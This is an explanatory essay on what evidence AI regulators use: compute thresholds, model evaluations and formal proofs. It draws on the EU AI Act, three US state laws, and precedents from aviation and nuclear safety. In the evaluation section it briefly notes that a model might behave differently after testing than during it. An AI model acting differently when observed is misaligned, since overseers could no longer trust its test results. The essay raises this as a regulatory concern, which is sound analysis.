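# Rules of Thumb or Formal Guarantees: What Evidence Should AI Regulation Rely On?

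## Three kinds of evidence a regulator can ask for

AI regulation is the body of law and official practice that governs how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence systems. Much of it aims to restrict the systems that could do serious harm and leave the others alone, but regulators cannot tell which are which by inspecting them. A general-purpose AI model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers everything the model will do. Regulators therefore need other evidence, and must decide beforehand what will count.

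Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it, but the regulator worries that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

An official who works by rule of thumb checks whether the computation used to train a model exceeds a threshold in the statute, and restricts the model only if it does. An official who relies on testing has experts question the model thousands of times, in many wordings and with every trick they know, and counts how often it gives usable help. Proof would start from a written statement of what the model must never output, and the company would have to show mathematically that no input in a given range can produce such an output.

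These approaches can give different results for the same model. A small model trained heavily on virology papers could fall below the compute threshold but do alarmingly well in the tests. Work on the proof might never start, because nobody has defined "help with a weapon" mathematically.

### Costs, checks and assumptions

A rule of thumb is a decision rule that uses one or a few easily measured numbers and ignores all other available information. In AI law the usual number is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It serves as a trigger, meaning that legal duties begin when it exceeds a set value. Such a rule takes almost no effort to apply, and a developer can work out before training starts whether the duties will apply.

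California has written these virtues into law. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year and aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. A rule of thumb still assumes that its number tracks the danger, and applying the rule, however carefully, produces no evidence about whether it does.

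Testing costs more but gives more direct evidence about the behavior that worries regulators. A model evaluation is a structured set of tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Its raw score describes only the cases that the testers tried. To extend the result to other cases, they need a statistical bound, which is a limit on the failure rate that holds with stated confidence if they sampled the test cases as assumed. A regulator can then compare the bound with the acceptable failure rate, δ, which is the highest rate of a given failure that it will tolerate. If δ is one in 10,000 and the testers can only show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the model does not pass, even if it failed no tests.

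The bound also applies only within an operating domain, the range of inputs and conditions that the safety claim covers. A bound from English-language tests does not cover conversations in Korean. Checking an evaluation requires access to the model, the test questions and some expertise, and the developer usually has the most of all three. Evaluations also rest on stronger assumptions than it may seem, because the test cases have to resemble real use, the graders have to recognise failures, and the model has to behave the same way after testing as it did during it.

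A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a written specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but a small computer program can check a finished one line by line, so the regulator does not have to trust whoever wrote it. The proof covers every case in the operating domain, including ones no tester would think of. However, the guarantee depends on the specification capturing the harm people care about, and on the mathematical description of the system matching the machine that runs.

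### Where the kinds overlap

These categories can overlap. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. It is a rule of thumb, since it uses only one number and an inspector can apply it without a calculator, but it is also a theorem. Its weakness is the assumption that the tests were drawn independently from the conditions of real use, and a far more elaborate statistical method would share that weakness.

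Proofs in turn rely on measurement. Suppose engineers prove that a car's braking software always stops the car short of an obstacle, as long as the distance sensor is accurate to within ten centimetres. They would still need to test whether the sensor is that accurate. If the tests can show only that its error exceeds ten centimetres less than once in 100,000 readings, the proof cannot support a stronger claim about the car on the road.

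A developer who wants to persuade a regulator will usually combine these kinds of evidence. Engineers in several industries do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case might contain a proof about one component, test results for another and a rule of thumb for the rest. The reader's job is to find where the argument relies most heavily on weak evidence.

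### What current law requires

Four laws now set evidence duties for the developers of the largest models, one in the European Union and three in American states.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold now under review. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date tools and "standardised protocols", and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

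The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested an official standard for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) combines light evaluations with a full assessment. Providers run the light evaluations, which are often automated, at trigger points they choose, such as a date, a stage of development or an amount of training compute. Before release, they carry out the full assessment, in which they identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

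Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

The American laws are very similar, and California's came first. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and later amendments brought it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and went further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

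All three states require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

| Law | Trigger | Main evidence | Outside check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | Model evaluations, adversarial tests, risk assessment | Commission can evaluate the model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
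| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, summaries of assessments | Developer discloses whether outsiders took part | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California; a new state office receives reports | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits from 2028 |

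None of the four requires a proof or sets a numerical failure rate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. California and Illinois use the same figures. The definition gives numbers for the severity of the harm but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

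Each state has large developers fill the gap by defining their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Samwald and colleagues likewise leave the criteria for acceptable risk to the provider. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sees a safeguard in making providers fix their criteria in advance, because they then cannot loosen them just before a release. This does constrain providers, but only to a degree, since a company in California may still loosen its criteria by rewriting its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

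Illinois's auditors will not close the gap either. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, the auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements and on the quality of its internal controls. Payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial stake in the other. These are sensible protections, but the audit is about compliance, so a developer could faithfully follow an undemanding framework and receive a clean report.

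*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, finds the same gap more widely. No major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and almost all existing AI standards govern how companies work rather than what their systems must achieve. The paper contrasts this with aviation, which has a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The delay is somewhat understandable because, as the paper points out, society has never agreed on a tolerable error rate for uses such as emergency response, and there is no accident record from which to derive one.

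This omission was already common in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, scored seventeen AI governance proposals and credited only four with quantitative risk bounds, including its own. It credited neither of the two versions of the EU AI Act on its list, but gave the American drug, aviation and nuclear regulators full marks. The contrast is fair, although a tick in a table is weak evidence of how those regulators work.

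These laws don't forbid stronger evidence. A provider that does not adhere to the EU's code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could presumably include a statistical bound or a proof.

### Errors and Goodhart's law

Any rule for sorting models will make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a harmless model that the rule flags as dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous model that it lets through. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones. It will catch nine dangerous models and miss one. It will also flag about 50 harmless models, so about five out of six of its alarms will be false, even though the test sounds accurate.

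Whether 50 false alarms are tolerable for the sake of nine catches depends on what happens to flagged models. They may be tolerable if a flagged model only has to undergo closer testing, but probably not if the law bans it. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes more resources to gather.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a regulator who sees only a finite sample of an AI model's behaviour and a provider who knows more. The paper works out when a rule can, in principle, keep out every non-compliant provider without excluding a compliant one. Its results assume that providers maximise their expected gains, which real companies may not do. It also acknowledges that placing the burden of proof on providers could raise the cost of entry and favour large incumbents.

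Providers who change their behavior in response to the rule are the harder problem. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. Goodhart's law, as the general form is now known, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it is used as a target. Much of the damage comes from gaming, or improving the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. A developer can stop training just below a compute threshold, or train a model on questions that resemble those in the test. Formal proof can be gamed too. A company can't fool a proof checker, but if it writes its own specification, it can choose one that is easy to meet.

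The law can also apply when nobody cheats. Suppose an unsafe model has a one in twenty chance of passing a test by luck. A developer trains twenty slightly different versions, all equally unsafe, tests each one honestly and releases one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The test is no worse than before, but a regulator who sees only the passing result will badly misjudge it. To interpret a pass, the regulator has to know how many attempts came before it.

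### Adoption, gaming and trust

We can compare these kinds of evidence using three tests. The simplest is adoption, meaning whether legislatures write the evidence into law and agencies then use it. The four laws are an early indication for AI. All of them combine a compute trigger with assessments that developers carry out themselves, and none requires proof.

Resistance to gaming is hard to judge from a statute because it depends on what happens after adoption, once companies have a financial stake in the result. The best evidence comes from cases where someone later measured what the official figure was meant to represent and could compare the two. Older fields of regulation are useful here because they have decades of such comparisons.

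Evidence deserves trust to the extent that its assumptions hold, someone without a stake in the answer can check it, and later events confirm it. A crude number with a known margin of error can therefore deserve more trust than a sophisticated assessment that only its author has seen. People may still trust the wrong evidence, believing a number because it has many decimal places or doubting a sound method because they cannot follow it.

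## Training compute as a legal trigger

All four laws use training compute as their trigger. Developers usually estimate the total number of operations rather than counting them, and for many language models the estimate takes a single multiplication.

### Estimating the number

A language model learns by predicting text, which it receives as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find out how to change each parameter, which costs about four more. With P parameters and D training tokens, total compute C is roughly:

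C ≈ 6 × P × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula as an approximation for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, comes to about 6.6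 × 10²³ FLOP.

Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin makes no difference to the two models above, but a provider who honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. The Commission generally wants developers to count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and generating private artificial training data, even data that the developer later threw away. The count excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which the new one learned.

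### The EU procedure

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is difficult to establish before a model exists, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training compute threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Because providers allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. They report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it.

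The provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark scores, or forecast scores if training is not finished. Good safeguards do not count as an argument, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties lapse, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

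The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the law as amended to July 2026, it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data and the number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

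Finally, the Commission can adjust the compute threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, which change details of a law without reopening the whole law.

### The American line and the revenue test

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is older than the state laws that use it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above it. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recounts that Newsom asked whether rules should depend on cost and computation at all, or on a system's actual risks. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

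The experts he then commissioned concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary" and that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as the number. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test, which New York and Illinois then copied.

Replacing the cost test with a revenue test was probably an improvement, because a cost test weakens as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, so a developer could have crossed SB 1047's compute threshold but stayed below its cost threshold. Cheaper chips do not weaken a revenue test in this way. However, revenue is a measure of the company, not the model, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could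 train one of the most capable models in the world and avoid the fuller duties.

Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European threshold and well below the American one, which is ten times as high. Based on compute alone, it would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none of the duties that the three states attach to frontier models.

### The case for the trigger

Heim and Koessler's paper, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, is the fullest defence of these thresholds. They argue that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but that no other measure works as well for identifying early on which models regulators should look at.

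A large part of the argument for using training compute is that a government can know the planned amount before training, when there is no model to test. It can then require, for instance, strong protection against theft while training is under way. Calculating compute also takes little work, and a cloud company could in principle check the figure from its own records without seeing the developer's code or data.

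Compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate the compute used in training to a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. For a given training method, a developer therefore cannot cut compute without making the model weaker. A legal trigger based on benchmark scores would be easier to game, since a developer might lower a model's score without changing much about what it can do.

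The weakness of this chain is that it has three links, and Heim and Koessler concede that none is perfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

They conclude that a compute threshold should only be a first filter, and that evaluations should decide which safeguards a model needs. EU law already works this way elsewhere. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its systemic risks, although a platform doesn't become dangerous at exactly that number.

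### How capable models can stay below the line

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that they were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She noted that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The thresholds also treat two models with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Cohere drew on the essay for its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds*, which suggested thresholds that adjust over time. The company builds language models and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objections deserve an answer on their merits.

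Her main evidence is that small models have improved very quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best models with up to 13 billion parameters went from an average score of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Much of this improvement came from better data and training methods, which let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

However, this evidence is partly about model size, which is different from training compute. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. When a developer improves a small model by training it for longer, the extra training counts toward a compute threshold.

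**Distillation** is a more serious problem. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related kinds of reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A model that would otherwise need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP might then need only 5 × 10²⁴ and fall below the EU threshold. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training text, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Generating the text takes comparatively little compute. A teacher with 400 billion parameters would use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token.

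Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their component networks, called experts. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if we count every parameter but 3.6 × 10²⁴ if we count only the active ones. Hooker complained that no policy specified which to use, and recommended counting all the experts. Under the Commission's later guidelines, providers are to count the operations the computer performs, which points to the lower figure. This settles most of the ambiguity, but it keeps more of these models below the threshold than counting every parameter would.

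**Modification by another company** can also leave a gap. The Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company adds 2.4 × 10²⁴, or 30 percent. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, yet it seems that neither company would have to notify anyone. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a stricter cut-off for American rules, 15 percent of the original compute, because general performance improves measurably around that point.

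**Reasoning at the time of use** may be the hardest case for training thresholds, which ignore the compute spent on running a finished model (inference compute). Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better with more compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rough conversion in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP.

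By the same rule, the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier would need only a hundredfold increase in inference compute to perform like a model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both the European and the American thresholds. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point. Extra inference is also expensive, although someone with a single harmful task in mind might well pay for it.

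Counting inference towards the legal threshold would be awkward, because a model's legal status would then depend on how somebody chose to run it. Ord considers adding a lower threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴, for models trained to use long reasoning, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the existing thresholds do not cover inference but are still useful for deciding which models to examine first.

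That is close to Heim and Koessler's own position, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hooker shows convincingly that compute is a bad measure of risk. Heim and Koessler agree, but reply that a first filter has to use something regulators can know early, which rules out most of the better measures. The main concern is then the risky models that the filter misses. The EU can address these through designation, but only if the Commission learns about a capable small model and has the staff to examine it.

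### Who checks the figure

All of this assumes that developers report their compute honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, American and British regimes and found that none had an independent technical way to verify the figures. Cloud companies' billing records could show how many hours a customer's chips ran, but not for developers who own their data centres. Counters built into the chips would help with those developers, but Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for wide adoption.

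Outsiders can catch only large errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, often infers compute from benchmark scores, and in its own checks these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates this rough can identify a model at ten times the threshold but not one 20 percent above it. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and rated only nine of those estimates as high-precision.

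The Commission can now demand better evidence, but its capacity is limited. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### The dispute over raising the EU line

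A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI's list of 33 models is already old, since its newest entries date from mid-2025. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (both ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals). The paper projects the world's total AI compute, assumes that about a third of it will go into training models for release, and divides that share among large and small models as developers did between 2017 and 2023. A regulator's workload could be smaller or larger than these counts suggest, because some of the models will never reach the European market and companies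 that modify existing models could add to the total.

The American threshold will also soon cover many more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast was then a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would suit a small regulator, but a developer could no longer be sure in advance whether the duties would apply, because that would depend on what its rivals trained. Older models could also drop out of scope without becoming any safer.

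By mid-2025 many people involved thought the EU's 2023 threshold was outdated. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the EU's code of practice, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ with regular reviews.

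Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would have drastically cut the number of models covered at the time. Epoch AI gave compute figures for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only two of those were above 10²⁶. Mistral Large 2, from France's leading AI developer, would have dropped out, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The compute threshold may need to go up or down over time. Regulators have reason to raise it as falling chip prices bring smaller companies into scope, or if there is evidence that models at the current level are fairly safe. But better training methods let the same amount of compute produce a more dangerous model, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler accept both arguments and recommend regular updates without saying whether the threshold should rise or fall.

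By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed itself on the threshold. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Lawmakers amended other parts of the AI Act that year, but the Commission's review of the threshold is still open. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a delegated act changing the threshold or of the Commission designating a model below it.

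Until the Commission updates the threshold, the rebuttal procedure may partly compensate for its being out of date. The Commission accepts that what counts as "most advanced" changes over time, so the provider of a model slightly above 10²⁵ can argue that its model no longer qualifies. Many of these arguments should succeed, but officials will have to assess each one separately.

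## Back-of-envelope risk estimates and acceptable-risk numbers

Training compute can help a regulator decide which models to examine, but it gives no estimate of how much harm they might do. The regulator can make a rough estimate with a few multiplications and compare it with a limit on acceptable risk. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such numbers for decades, with mixed results.

### Multiplying guesses

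Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and each year one in 10,000 of them tries to get its help with a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. That is 1,000 people a year. If the safeguards miss one in ten, the chatbot helps 100 of them. If one in 20 of those then succeeds in an attack that would otherwise have failed, the chatbot adds five successful attacks a year. At $400,000 of damage each, the total is $2 million a year.

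These numbers are fictional, but a real estimate would have much the same structure. The developer would know roughly how many users it has, but the other four factors would come from small samples or guesses.

Analysts often describe an uncertain factor with a lognormal distribution, which treats a value three times too high as exactly as likely as one three times too low. Suppose all five factors have a 90 percent range that runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The 90 percent range for the product is therefore a factor of

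3^√5 ≈ 11.7

either way. The true cost could be as low as $170,000 or as high as $23 million.

This distribution has a long upper tail, so the average cost is about $6 million, three times the middle estimate. If the regulator's limit were $10 million, an estimate of $2 million would look safe, but the true cost would have about a one in seven chance of exceeding the limit.

Knowing the exact number of users would narrow the range only to ninefold. The assumption that the errors are independent matters far more. If one optimistic person chooses all five numbers and errs in the same direction each time, the errors don't cancel, and the range widens to 3⁵, or 243-fold either way.

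### Where aviation's one in a billion came from

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour began as a back-of-envelope calculation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, describes this history in an appendix to its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of them. They concluded that system failures in Concorde should cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

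This total was hard to apply, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it without analysing all its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, such as a total loss of flight control, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The Joint Aviation Authorities, a body of European regulators, gave the same derivation in its *System Design and Analysis* and described the figure of a hundred as "assumed, arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each and still have three times the intended total risk.

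The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to a single failure condition, and the FAA warns that it is not an accident-rate goal, although people often quote it as one. Meeting it is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. A manufacturer can't use the number to defend a design in which one broken part could bring down the aircraft, because the fail-safe principle rules out such designs however unlikely the break. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft built under the whole system, including fail-safe design and engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe in service. The arithmetic behind those values was crude, but regulators could check over decades of flying whether it was good enough.

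The JAA did not apply the number directly to software, which matters for anyone who wants to use it for AI. According to its guidance, this is because engineers cannot feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain in a program after testing. The guidance instead refers them to separate standards for how developers write and check the code. Testing a whole system would not solve the problem, since by the rule of three it would take about three billion failure-free hours to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

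### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers could not estimate risk from an accident rate, because no commercial reactor had yet suffered a core melt. The Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes an early meeting about the project in March 1972. The final report, usually called WASH-1400, came out in October 1975 under the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

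Rasmussen's team divided the reactor into parts whose failure rates they could estimate. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and traces the possible sequences of events as safety systems work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in a core melt.

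Multiplying failure probabilities works well if the faults are independent. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000. But if a fire also knocks out both pumps once in 1,000 demands, the chance of losing both is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the original figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is easy to leave out of an estimate.

In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no side. In its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had too little data, did not deal adequately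 with common-cause failures and used some wrong statistical methods. Other errors overstated the risk, such as giving no credit to operators who improvise during an accident. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis told Robert MacNeil it was "exactly right" that the findings might be correct but nobody could measure whether they were.

The electricity industry's research institute (EPRI) thought the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so, according to a journal article also called *WASH-1400* (1981). A contractor, Science Applications, Inc., compared the two reviews in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* and concluded that the estimated average was most likely 12 times too high and the error bounds 13 times too narrow.

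The public and policymakers read the executive summary far more than the rest of the report, but the summary put too little emphasis on the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues found that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

The review group called the method itself sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever give high confidence that a core melt was very unlikely. The method had already helped find weak points. In one type of reactor, the study traced the largest part of the core-melt risk to a problem with a check valve, and the affected plants dealt with it.

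WASH-1400 had also identified small leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and the group complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. About six months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open after a routine disturbance, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 was useful for identifying which kinds of failure needed attention, even though its estimates of absolute risk were poor. The NRC now gives probabilistic risk assessment a major role in regulation, alongside engineering judgment.

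### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

AI systems lack aviation's long service record, and their parts are less well understood than a nuclear reactor's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) nevertheless argues that companies and regulators should start deciding how much risk is too much. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might forbid a release that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one in 1,000. A capability threshold is instead based on what the model can do, such as guide a novice through making a weapon.

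Risk thresholds have clear advantages. Officials can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which makes it harder to accidentally treat one much more strictly than the other. A limit fixed in advance, like the criteria in the EU's code, is harder to loosen once the results are known. Companies can also choose the cheapest way to meet it.

Choosing the number is difficult, and other industries offer little guidance. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. When a risk falls between limits like these, regulators in many industries require operators to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. But the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000 across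 industries and countries, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from elsewhere, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

For harms that already exist, such as cybercrime, acceptable-risk numbers would usually limit the increase that a model causes. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It's also unclear what to compare the model with. If every company assumes that its rivals will soon release something equally dangerous, each can claim that its own model adds almost no risk.

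Their main reservation is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers can check with much less uncertainty through full model evaluations. A company with a high risk estimate might still have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests, but the decision would not rest on the estimate alone.

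The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach. For the main systemic risks, providers must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and they may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current level. Providers must also justify how they use the tiers to decide that a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Since providers choose their own criteria and the code sets no minimum margin, two providers could accept very different risks and both comply.

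### An attempt to calculate cyber risk

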